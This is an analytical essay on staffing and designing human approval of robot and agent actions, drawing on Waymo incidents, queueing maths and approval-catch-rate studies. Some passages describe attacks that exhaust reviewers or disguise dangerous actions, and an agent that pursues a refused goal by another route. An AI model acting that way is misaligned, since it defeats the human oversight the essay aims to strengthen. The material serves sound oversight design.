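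| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, Philippines | 250 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms to the person, 80 ms back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | – | – |

Markey's office treats the spread as a serious risk and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. That is a good reason not to steer a car from another continent, but a much weaker objection to giving advice, for which the office says no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay. Sending the request and returning the answer together take about 0.3 seconds for a US centre and 0.5 for one abroad. If the person needs 20 seconds to respond, the network accounts for 1.5% or 2.4% of the total time.

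The more important figures are missing. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles ask for help. Waymo told the senator in its letter that the average time from request to advice, including the time the person spends on the request, is "a matter of seconds", but gave no exact figure or worst case. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, gave no times, but said that a truck should stay safe if nobody responds, for instance by pulling off the freeway.

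### Understanding a scene from a distance

Before deciding, a person needs to perceive what is there, understand what it means and predict what will happen next, which psychologists call situation awareness. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, 34 people watched animated clips of a three-lane road, lasting 1 to 20 seconds, and rebuilt the scene from memory. According to the summary in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021), they needed 7 to 20 seconds to reproduce the layout and 20 seconds or more to judge how fast the other cars were going.

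Those people only had to watch a screen, but a remote assistant has some steps to complete first. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes an operator who receives a notification, checks and confirms it, connects to the vehicle and only then assesses the situation. One of the paper's experts added that remote driving pays only if operators do other work between calls, such as monitoring the fleet, so the person who answers will often be busy when the call arrives.

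Mutzenich and colleagues also review field trials of semi-autonomous vehicles on rough terrain. Operators in these trials took about 29 seconds to understand the situation when the request gave the cause, such as a planned route that had failed, and 162 seconds on average when it did not. The 133-second difference is longer than the whole time budget at bed 12. "Wristband doesn't match the order" is therefore a far better request than "Assistance needed", and it is no harder to send.

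More information doesn't always help. Mutzenich (2022), in *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, found that adding a rear-view camera feed made people's awareness of the scene worse. The form of the answer matters as well. In *Introducing ROADS* (2025), 23 people with no experience of the job guided simulated cars through roadworks, with one to four requests arriving together and 120 seconds to resolve them all. They could draw a path, click a series of points or choose among paths that the software proposed. They missed more requests as the number rose, and with four at once, drawing was much the worst method. Choosing a path left cars waiting for the least time. It also felt easier, with an average workload rating of 6.1 on a 20-point scale, against 9.7 for drawing. These were young volunteers in a simulator, but the direction of the result is plausible for a nurse with a tablet.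 (A short list of options can also steer people to a wrong answer, which is a separate problem.)

There is little evidence on answer times for other kinds of robot. Mutzenich and colleagues mention a company that has remotely controlled delivery robots and forklifts since 2017, but give no answer times. Mutzenich's thesis includes a forklift study that compared flat and curved screens and found that operators could benefit from variable video feeds. None of this evidence shows how long a pharmacist will take to answer a request about a held dose, so a hospital would have to time its own staff before deciding how many it needs.

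### How many people to have on duty

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The ratio has probably changed since, because the service had reached 15 US cities by August, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). In February, Waymo also gave more than 400,000 rides a week. Having 70 assistants on duty around the clock provides 11,760 staff hours a week, or at most 106 seconds of help per ride on average. That is consistent with cars that mostly drive themselves, but we can't calculate from it how long a car waits for an answer.

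The wait depends on how requests bunch together. Suppose 100 robots each ask twice an hour, an answer takes 20 seconds on average, and two people are on duty. The workload is

A = 200 × 20 ÷ 3,600 = 1.11

On average 1.11 people are busy, so each of the two is occupied 56% of the time. That sounds comfortable. But requests arrive at random and some answers take longer than others, so both people will sometimes be busy at once. The Erlang C formula, which comes from telephone engineering, gives the chance of this. For two people it simplifies to

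chance of waiting = A² ÷ (2 + A) = 0.40

mean wait = 0.40 × 20 ÷ (2 − A) = 9 seconds

The 9-second average wait includes the 60% of requests that don't wait. The rest wait 22.5 seconds on average, and about 3% of all requests, five or six an hour, wait more than a minute before anyone looks at them. A hospital with a two-minute limit should focus on these long waits rather than the average.

Small changes have large effects:

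| Situation | Requests that wait | Mean wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 requests an hour, 20-second answers, two people | 40% | 9 s |
| The same, but answers take 30 seconds | 76% | 68 s |
| 400 requests an hour, 20-second answers, three people | 55% | 14 s |
| 400 requests an hour, 20-second answers, two people | Eventually all | Keeps growing |
| 200 requests an hour, 60-second answers, five people | 33% | 12 s |

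In the second row, answers take 50% longer and the wait grows more than sevenfold. In the fourth, two people can answer 360 requests an hour but 400 arrive, so the backlog grows by 40 an hour. After three hours, 120 requests are waiting and a new one waits about 20 minutes. In the last row, each answer takes a minute, which is realistic if the person has to work out what is going on. The hospital then needs five people to get roughly the wait it expected with two.

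### A shared pool or a named approver

These calculations assume that either approver can answer any request. The hospital might prefer to give each approver a fixed group of 50 robots, so that everyone knows who decides. The workload per person is the same, but requests may now wait for one approver while the other is free.

| Arrangement | Requests that wait | Mean wait | Waits over a minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
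| Two people share 100 robots | 40% | 9 s | 3% |
| Two people have 50 robots each | 56% | 25 s | 15% |
| Twenty people share 1,000 robots | 1% | Under 0.1 s | Almost none |

If approvers all answer equally fast, pooling them shortens the total time from request to answer, and larger pools shorten it further. However, a named approver may know the robots, the ward and the patients, and so need less time to understand each question. If that familiarity cuts the average answer from 20 seconds to 16, the total time is about 29 seconds under either arrangement. A saving of four seconds seems plausible, given how much time people spend understanding a scene.

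The stronger argument against relying on one named approver is that they will sometimes be away. About 17 requests pile up during a ten-minute break. A sensible compromise is to ask the named approver first and pass the request to the pool if they haven't opened it within a few seconds.

A pool is also smaller than it looks if its members can't all do the same work. Waymo matches each request with an agent certified for that kind of task, and only a specialised US team handles the most complex ones. There are good safety reasons for this, but it means that only certified agents who are free can take a given request, and there may be well below 70 of them. Similarly, if a hospital has two pharmacists and six nurses on duty and only the pharmacists may check an order, at most two of the eight are available to check it.

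### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are able to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced this check out of caution when its fleet was young, and it had worked in smaller outages. Waymo (2026) later gave the state's Public Utilities Commission a timeline:

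| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12:00 | First dark signals; cars cross them without notable trouble |
| About 15:00 | Waymo begins returning cars to depots because its own facilities are losing power |
| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests rise far above normal and answers slow down |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up efforts to park or recall its cars |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still off |

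A car that has asked for confirmation waits for the answer, and during San Francisco's December power outage some Waymo robotaxis waited at junctions. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, so most crossings went fine, but a stopped car also blocks the traffic behind it. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that video played at a city hearing showed fire engines and buses stuck behind Waymos.

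At first Waymo wouldn't publish the number of stops. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a regulators' conference on 9 January, the company spoke only of a "small number of instances" of blocked emergency vehicles. Waymo released the count three weeks later. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its vehicles spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, the car couldn't proceed without outside help. The car eventually drove on by itself in over 96% of cases, and people retrieved it in the rest.

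Waymo points out that the count includes stops for ordinary congestion and other drivers' behaviour, and that nobody can be certain the car needed help in every case. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, writes of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but 1,593 is the number of stops, and many cars must have stopped more than once. Still, the 96% figure means that nearly all of these cars were able to drive on, and many of them may have needed only a quick yes.

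Accounts of the harm differ. In its filing, Waymo mentions two cars that emergency workers had to move themselves. According to SFCTA's summary of the 2 March 2026 hearing, at least three Waymos directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters' way at two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

Other queues jammed besides the one for remote assistance. The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one staff member was on hold for 53 minutes, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the hearing, said that the law requires an answer within 30 seconds. The mayor got through by contacting Waymo's leadership directly. A passenger told Fortune (2025) that they tried customer support for about three minutes from a stationary car,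 then gave up and walked.

A staff shortage may not have been the only cause of the delays. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Smith suspects that the industry has poor systems for sorting, queuing and reassigning requests when they exceed capacity, which could make delays grow beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Answering requests in order of arrival can then waste effort, because the car at the back can't move until the one in front has its answer. Waymo hasn't published how many requests came in, how long each one waited or how many assistants were working that evening, so outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed.

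Waymo's staff now get an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. They can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of questions. At the hearing, the company apologised and said that it had adjusted its driving software, trained its hotline staff further and created a kind of triage for urgent problems. It declined to tell the supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic, how many vehicles there are per remote operator, or when it would have more capacity.

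The changes deal with this failure, but others followed. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that cars ran out of charge over the holiday and blocked traffic in the same city. A remote assistant's confirmation cannot move a car with a flat battery. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its software in November 2026 over closed freeway lanes and junctions under manual control.

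### When every robot asks at once

Erlang C assumes that requests are independent, meaning that one robot's question doesn't make another's more likely. The staffing example averages 3.3 requests a minute. If those requests were independent, more than ten would arrive in the same minute about once a day, and more than twenty practically never. But in a blackout, every car meets the same dead traffic lights at the same time. Requests from hospital robots also share causes, such as a faulty wristband printer, new packaging or a software update.

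Suppose the printer fails overnight and all 100 robots meet a mismatch in the same minute. The robots normally send that many requests in half an hour. Two people who take 20 seconds per answer can finish only 12 within the two-minute limit, so the other 88 miss it. The last request waits 16 minutes before someone looks at it, and the average wait is about 8 minutes. A manager who checked only the hourly load would not see that there were too few people to handle such a surge.

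When the pool of people grows in proportion to the fleet, waits get shorter if a failure is local, but not if every robot needs help at once. With 1,000 robots and 20 people, the last robot would again wait 16 minutes if they all asked together, although the same pool has almost no queue on a normal day. If those robots are spread evenly across ten hospitals and the printer fails at only one, about nine people are free when the requests arrive, and the last of the 100 robots waits around a minute and a half. Waymo's assistants serve all its cities, which presumably shortened the waits in San Francisco, though clearly not enough.

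A builder can estimate the worst case with one line of arithmetic. If c people take s seconds per answer and the time budget is B seconds, they can answer about

N = c × B ÷ s

simultaneous requests in time. For the hospital, that is 2 × 120 ÷ 20 = 12. At the 64 seconds that the pharmacist took at bed 12, two pharmacists could answer only two, because neither would finish a second question before the deadline.

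### Shortening the queue

Prior approval reduces the number of requests a robot has to send by letting a person decide on a whole class of actions in advance, as Waymo's staff in effect do when they mark a region as blacked out. If 400 requests an hour are more than two people can handle, prior approval for a quarter of them cuts the mean wait to about 45 seconds, and prior approval for half cuts it to 9 seconds. But the person is approving cases they haven't seen, so robots across the fleet will repeat any mistake in the approval. A pharmacist could reasonably approve in advance sending any dose with an unreadable label back to the pharmacy, but nobody should approve in advance opening drawers despite a mismatch.

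Batching also replaces many questions with one, but it does so after the questions have arrived. If 40 mismatches come from the same printer, the pharmacy lead can decide once whether the robots should stop handling medicines until someone fixes it. Mutzenich and colleagues describe a similar scheme at Nissan, in which an operator draws a path around an obstacle for one car and the system shares it with the others. Batching works only for the part of the question that the cases share. A nurse still has to identify each patient, and two of the 40 mismatches might have another cause.

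Some requests become unnecessary while the robot waits for an answer. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent responds. Bogg and Birrell, in *How a Visual Alert Reduced Unnecessary Human Intervention in an Automated Vehicle*, tested a display with a timer for stationary vehicles and an alert that appeared ten seconds after a vehicle stopped. People made fewer unnecessary interventions with it. A ward robot could likewise spend ten seconds on a second scan before asking, and should drop the question if the scan settles the matter. If it doesn't, the robot has ten fewer seconds to get an answer.

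Ranking requests by deadline puts the most urgent first. A robot blocking the way to a resuscitation should come before one carrying a vitamin tablet. Smith's point about cars blocking each other suggests also ranking requests by how many others they would release. But ranking doesn't let staff answer more requests in time. In the printer example, it only determines which 12 robots get a timely answer. The software should therefore drop requests that can no longer meet their deadline and send those robots to their fallback, or staff will spend the whole emergency answering questions that have just expired.

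Adding staff is the obvious remedy, but it is expensive. To answer 100 simultaneous requests within two minutes at 20 seconds each, the hospital would need 17 people, and on a normal day 15 of them would have almost nothing to do. Mahmood wants Waymo to be able to "flex to a much larger workforce in emergencies". An alert about a spike in requests helps only if there are trained people to call.

Local staff can help in ways that remote staff can't. A nurse on the ward can see the patient without relying on a camera feed, and can push the robot out of a doorway. Motional, another robotaxi company, sends field staff when remote help fails. Speakers at the San Francisco hearing discussed paying delivery companies such as DoorDash to assist stalled cars. But local help takes staff time that may not appear in the robot's budget. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, complained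 that its responders had become "a default roadside assistance". Nurses could easily end up in the same position, so the hospital should count the time they spend on robots as part of what the robots cost.

The last option is to run fewer robots. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, reduces the number of robotaxis available, brings in more staff or moves sessions to another centre. This seems the soundest of the published policies because it ties the size of the fleet to the staff on duty. Regulators can also set the limit. China long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but has since relaxed the rule, according to Human Progress. A fixed ratio is crude because it doesn't account for how often the robots ask or how long they can safely wait. LexisNexis (2025) reports that Koopman and Missy Cummings, another specialist in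 autonomous vehicles, want additional permits for fleets above a certain size, so that companies have to show they can cope with a large-scale failure.

For the hospital, the formula gives a better limit. With two people, 20-second answers and a two-minute budget, no more than 12 robots should be able to ask the same question at once. The hospital could arrange this by staggering its medicine rounds. Lengthening the budget works just as well if the robots can safely hold their doses for 17 minutes, which is long enough for the same two people to answer all 100.

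## Getting a sound decision from the human

A fast answer helps only if it is right. Deferring to a person works only if they refuse dangerous actions when shown them. In the largest published test of whether people do this, software developers did very poorly.

### How many bad actions approval catches

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, lets a language model run commands on a developer's computer. By default, it used to ask the developer to approve them, but in August 2026 Anthropic replaced those prompts with an automated check. Anthropic gives its reasons in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In ordinary use, people approved 97% of the prompts. That rate alone doesn't show that they approved carelessly, because most commands are safe.

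Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run a trial with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked in a test environment and knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. (The dangerous command never ran.)

The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published counts are enough to fill in the whole comparison:

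| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Adding a tester after the check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic seems to have had a commercial reason to make human approval look bad, since a low score for human approval supports the product change it was announcing. Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026), an opinion piece from a company that sells customer-service agents, claims that Anthropic had less reason to do so than any other company. Anthropic's announcement also doesn't give the share of safe commands that the check blocked in the trial, and a check that blocked everything would catch 100% of the dangerous ones. But neither the commercial motive nor the missing figure explains why the testers approved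 910 dangerous commands.

People did better in Yan's (2026) *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The participants, who had no software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the seven. 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. Some participants may have welcomed the extra help, so 40% isn't purely an error rate. Yan's prompts also described each action in plain language, which may partly explain why people caught more.

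### What carries over to a robot

People who approve robot actions will probably also block fewer dangerous ones as they answer more requests. Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In the staffing example, two people together answer 200 requests an hour, so each would reach 50 in half an hour.

The 13.6% figure probably doesn't apply to a nurse approving a robot's action. Shell commands are hard to read, and the testers had no project of their own to lose, whereas a nurse knows the work and can see the patient. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared 13 studies of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. The evidence for this bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Many of the studies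 that found it used online workers with no stake in the result.

The 89% figure doesn't apply to the ward robot either. Anthropic's check evaluates commands inside a computer, where it can look up facts such as whether a code repository is public. A check on the robot would need facts about the physical world, such as who is in the bed.

In Anthropic's data, users rejected 3% of requests to run a single command but 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. They may have rejected many plans because they wanted something different, not because they saw a danger, but they were evidently reading them. This suggests that the ward robot should ask one question about giving this dose to this patient, rather than separate questions about the route, the arm and the drawer.

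A poor catch rate also makes asking less worthwhile. The earlier cost example assumed that asking a human cut the error rate from 2% to 0.5%, which made a question worth up to 150 units. If the human caught only 13.6% of the errors, the same question would be worth about 27 units.

### The school bus in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), gives this sequence:

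1. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
2. Three other cars passed the bus.
3. The Waymo asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed.
5. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same.

Nobody crashed, but the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites this case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances. All seven that answered the senator had said that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The doubt seems justified, because a vehicle asks for help when it can't confidently identify what is in front of it, which is also when it is least able to recognise a wrong answer. The same would be true of a ward robot that asked whether a smudged label reads 5 mg or 50 mg.

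Markey's office asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information, but neither seems to explain what happened. The office's complaint about licences concerns Waymo's overseas staff, and this agent was in Michigan. The network delay to a US centre is typically a fraction of a second, and the car had already stopped for the bus when it sent its request. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause, and its preliminary report doesn't describe what the agent saw or how long they looked.

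The wording of the question may have contributed, because it was about a fact and left out what the car would do with the answer. A wrong "no" could have killed a child, while a wrong "yes" would only have made an empty car wait briefly. In a safer design, the car would accept "yes" at once, but after a "no" it could show the agent the stop arms again, or ask a second person, before it moved.

The cars' software was also at fault. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that regulators are reviewing whether an update fixed the cars' tendency to slow or stop for school buses and then pass them. Most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had updated every affected car.

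### Why people approve bad actions

The most familiar explanation is approval fatigue, in which people who receive many requests stop examining them. Anthropic's trial fits this, since the share of dangerous commands that testers caught fell from 17% to 5% as they saw more prompts, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been hastier to begin with. But fatigue can't be the main problem in that trial, because even testers who had seen few prompts missed about 83% of the dangerous commands.

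Tired users also turn off approval requests. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In 80 of the 290 reports of agents mishandling files examined in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. On a ward, staff might similarly bypass a wristband check by keeping a spare wristband taped to the trolley, because it always scans.

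People also defer to the machine's suggestion. Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should I Believe?*, showed 176 people a video in which a home healthcare robot tells a user to take a medicine at 4 pm, though the user remembers 5 pm. When asked what they would do in the user's place, 113 people chose the robot's time (68% of those who chose between the two) and 53 chose the remembered time. Many followed the robot even though they suspected it had malfunctioned or somebody had changed its settings.

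Half of the participants saw a robot that explained itself and showed its records. Of those who chose one of the two times, 63% followed this robot, compared with 73% for the robot that explained nothing, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanation did change whom participants blamed for the discrepancy. Only 22% of those who saw it blamed the user, for example for a faulty memory, compared with 50% of those who didn't. Another 35% of those who saw it thought that someone else had changed the robot's information. Participants were watching a video about a fictional user, and the robot may have been right, so the study measures how often people deferred to the robot, not how often they were wrong to do so.

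In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), however, members of the general public and people at the US Military Academy rejected correct AI advice on an identification task more often than they accepted wrong advice. They accepted wrong advice in only 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other. They had given their own answer before seeing the AI's, which may be why so few were misled. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which making people decide first reduced over-reliance. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), people are more likely to agree with a decision if they see it before forming their own.

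The effort of disagreeing also affects whether people do it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels and corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work. HEM, Sato's draft for routing questions to people, wrongly makes disagreeing more work than approving, so a hurried nurse would find it easiest to approve. An ordinary approval needs no explanation, but anyone who ends the session must give a written safety reason, and anyone who redirects the robot must specify another action and explain why.

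Remote staff are also limited to what the cameras show. In *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload in Simulated Teledriving of a Vehicle*, people driving a simulated car remotely finished almost all the tasks faster with a view from the roof than with one from the driver's position, and they drove no less safely. A ward robot's camera may likewise show the blanket well but the patient's wrist poorly. The builder can test this by freezing the screen during a simulated request and asking the operator what is in the room. *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025) uses such pauses to measure awareness in people supervising two robot vehicles.

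Finally, a request interrupts whatever the person was doing. There is little evidence on the effects. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each of the 18 actions, but they had no other work to interrupt. A nurse counting tablets for another patient may lose count, and that mistake wouldn't appear in the robot's log.

### What a request should show

A person can refuse a bad action only if the request shows what is bad about it. In 31 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the prompt showed a command without its effects. For instance, approving "python3 setup.py" allows whatever code is in that file to run. A request to "open drawer 3" has the same problem, because the danger depends on who receives the tablet.

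A request should contain at least these things:

| Item | At bed 12 |
| --- | --- |
| The exact action | Unlock drawer 3 and hand one named tablet to this patient |
| The live scene | The patient, for the nurse; a current photo of the packet, for the pharmacist |
| What is uncertain | The wristband and the order name different people |
| What nobody can undo | A swallowed tablet |
| The alternatives | Return the medicine, or wait while someone establishes who the patient is |
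| The deadline | A clock time |
| The default | The drawer stays locked and the nurse in charge gets an alert |

HEM's request covers about half of this, but has no required field for the live scene, irreversibility or what happens if nobody answers. It must include a summary of the agent's trust score and its recent trend. Sato intends this as context, but an approver who reads that the fleet planner is highly trusted may examine its request less carefully.

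Here is a poor request for the nurse:

> **Assistance needed at bed 12.** The robot is ready to give the scheduled dose. It has found a minor ID discrepancy, probably a printing error. Confidence: 96%. Continue?
>
> **[Yes]** [Report a problem]

The request recommends an answer before the nurse has looked at the patient. "Minor" and "probably" are guesses by the software, and it isn't clear what the 96% refers to. Saying yes takes one tap, while saying no seems to lead to a form. The request leaves out the drug, the deadline and what happens if the nurse walks away.

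A better request would be:

> **Who is in bed 12? Please answer by 08:12:55.**
>
> The wristband doesn't match the medicine order. Drawer 3 is locked.
>
> Ask the patient for their full name and date of birth, and enter what they say. Don't copy the wristband.
>
> [Enter name and date of birth] [I can't identify the patient] [Return the medicine]
>
> If the details match the order, a pharmacist will check the order, and then the robot will offer the patient one tablet. This can't be undone once the patient swallows the tablet. If you don't answer in time, the drawer stays locked and the nurse in charge gets an alert.

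Withholding the patient's name makes the nurse establish the patient's identity before the robot reveals whom the order is for, and it keeps the name off a screen that visitors can read. The drug's name can appear on the nurse's own tablet computer after the identity check. The deadline is more than a minute before the robot's own because the pharmacist needs time to check the order.

The pharmacist needs a different request, one that shows the order, the patient's recorded allergies and a timestamped photo of the packet. The confirm button should stay disabled until the pharmacist enters something that requires reading, such as the dose. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. Comparing a packet with an order is easy in this sense, but evaluating two paragraphs of the planner's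 reasoning isn't.

A refusal should apply to the purpose of the action, not only to one command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports an interview with a software practitioner who refused several of an agent's requests and then watched it continue by another approach. Similarly, if the nurse refuses to open drawer 3, the fleet planner might send a second robot with the same tablet. The gate should therefore block that dose for that patient, whichever robot brings it, until somebody has resolved the mismatch.

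### Evidence from outside the agent

If the agent writes the request, the nurse is judging the agent's account of the action. A robot that has misread the wristband will report a match, and the request will look normal. Zhu and Cai count an agent's work as verifiable only if evidence from outside the model's own account can confirm it.

The account may also be deliberately misleading. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on attacks that wear reviewers out with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries. For example, someone who had tampered with the fleet planner could describe a controlled drug as a routine painkiller.

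HEM uses software to find evaluative adjectives, urgent language and one-sided talk of losses in the agent's descriptions of the options and replace them with standard text. This would remove "minor" and "probably" from the poor request. But a neutral statement such as "The wristband matches the order" could still be false.

The gate should therefore collect the evidence itself. It can take the order from the prescribing system, the scan from the scanner and the photo from the camera, each with its source and time, and keep the agent's explanation in a separate box. One of HEM's privacy rules limits this evidence. When a sensor reading crosses a threshold, the request may include which limit was crossed and when, but not the reading itself. The pharmacist would learn that the medicine drawer got too warm, but not whether it had reached 26 degrees or 40, which could determine whether the tablets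 are still usable.

Even a photo is only partly independent evidence if it comes from the camera that misread the wristband. A person may notice that the image is blurred but can't see anything outside the frame. The patient's stated name is better evidence because it doesn't pass through the robot's sensors.

### Fewer requests

The usual remedy for approval fatigue is to ask less often. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated its effect with 125 coding actions, most of them deliberately difficult to judge. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes for the first C requests. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%:

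reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, requests so far − C))

With C = 25, the reviewer reaches the bottom at the 65th request. Asking about every action let 57% of the dangerous actions through, while the best setting asked about 64% of all actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Asking less often also helped against an attack that hides one bad action among 50 harmless ones. The attack succeeded 40% of the time when the software asked about 88% of routine actions, and never when it asked about 26%.

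Turan acknowledges that the benefit follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. No real person reviewed anything. The assumption that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's trial.

Yan's experiment with real people is less favourable. It compared three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Prompts per person | Out-of-task actions approved when asked | Out-of-task actions blocked |
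| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person decides on every action | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| Model screens actions and asks about some | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| Person sets standing rules in advance | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

People who received fewer prompts didn't examine them more carefully. Those who set standing rules did worst, mainly because they chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of what they were asked about. Yan recruited some of the standing-rules group later, without random assignment, which weakens the comparison. Also, 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so fewer prompts could still help over a twelve-hour shift. But halving the questions won't necessarily double the attention given to each.

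The participants felt equally in control in all three arrangements, so a staff survey about the robots would be a poor way to find out whether approval works.

### A second approver and test requests

A second approver adds limited protection. If two of Anthropic's testers had each caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands independently, together they would have caught about 25%. But they would probably tend to miss the same commands, which would make the total lower. The testers caught only 5% of the commands that the automated check had missed, so some commands seem to have been hard for both people and the check to catch. The risk of shared misses is another reason to give the nurse and the pharmacist different facts to check, and neither should see the other's answer before giving their own.

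Test requests with known answers can measure how well approval works. The hospital occasionally sends the pharmacist a fictitious order with a dangerous dose and records whether the pharmacist refuses it. Anthropic's vendor did essentially this. Such requests may also keep people alert, because they know some requests really are wrong, though the trial didn't test that.

A few tests can't measure one pharmacist's catch rate precisely. If a pharmacist catches 18 of 20 test errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. If the whole team catches 90 of 100, the range narrows to about 82–95%. The hospital should therefore use the tests to judge its approval requests and staffing rather than to rank pharmacists.

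The gate must never be able to act on a test answer, and it shouldn't send tests while real requests are waiting. Each test uses up some of the attention it is meant to measure. The nurse's part is harder to test because software can't put a fictitious patient in bed 12. The hospital would need drills with a volunteer wearing the wrong wristband.

### HEM's fatigue rule

HEM is designed to detect fatigue and then force the approver to rest. In its example, an agent that buys supplies for a company sends 47 requests in 90 minutes. By the 40th approval, the approver's decision time has fallen from 45 seconds to under 3. HEM then blocks further approvals from that person for 30 minutes.

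The rule depends on a readiness score between 0 and 1, a weighted average of five parts. Here it is for two people who approve everything within three seconds early in a shift. One gives no written reasons, and the other pastes one in whenever HEM recommends it:

| Part of the score | Weight | No reasons | Pasted reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision speed compared with normal | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
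| Variety of decisions | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Written reasons where recommended | 0.20 | 0 | 1 |
| Time on duty | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| No signs of strong emotion | 0.15 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score** | | **0.35** | **0.55** |

The rest period begins when the score is below 0.40 and at least one other sign is present, such as three consecutive approvals in under ten seconds each. Only the first person meets both conditions and has to rest, so the second can carry on even though neither is reading the requests.

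A quick answer can still be careful. A nurse who has looked after the same patient all week can identify them in three seconds. A rule based on a person's normal speed works better for a pharmacist who answers requests all day than for a nurse who gets two in a shift, which is too few to establish what is normal.

A 30-minute rest is 15 times the two-minute budget for a waiting robot. Sato requires a second person who can take requests during the rest, so a hospital with one pharmacist at night couldn't use the rule. In the staffing example, two people receive 200 requests an hour and each can answer 180. When one rests, the other goes from answering 100 requests an hour to 180, and the queue still grows. After half an hour, about ten requests are waiting, and a new one waits more than three minutes. The remaining person is then likely to trigger the same rule.

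When the rest ends, HEM shows the first person any requests that are still pending. Most of the robots should have gone to their fallback long before then, so the gate should close their requests instead of showing them again. During the rest, HEM sensibly blocks only approvals, so the tired person can still redirect a robot or end its session. The draft doesn't make clear whether new requests reach that person.

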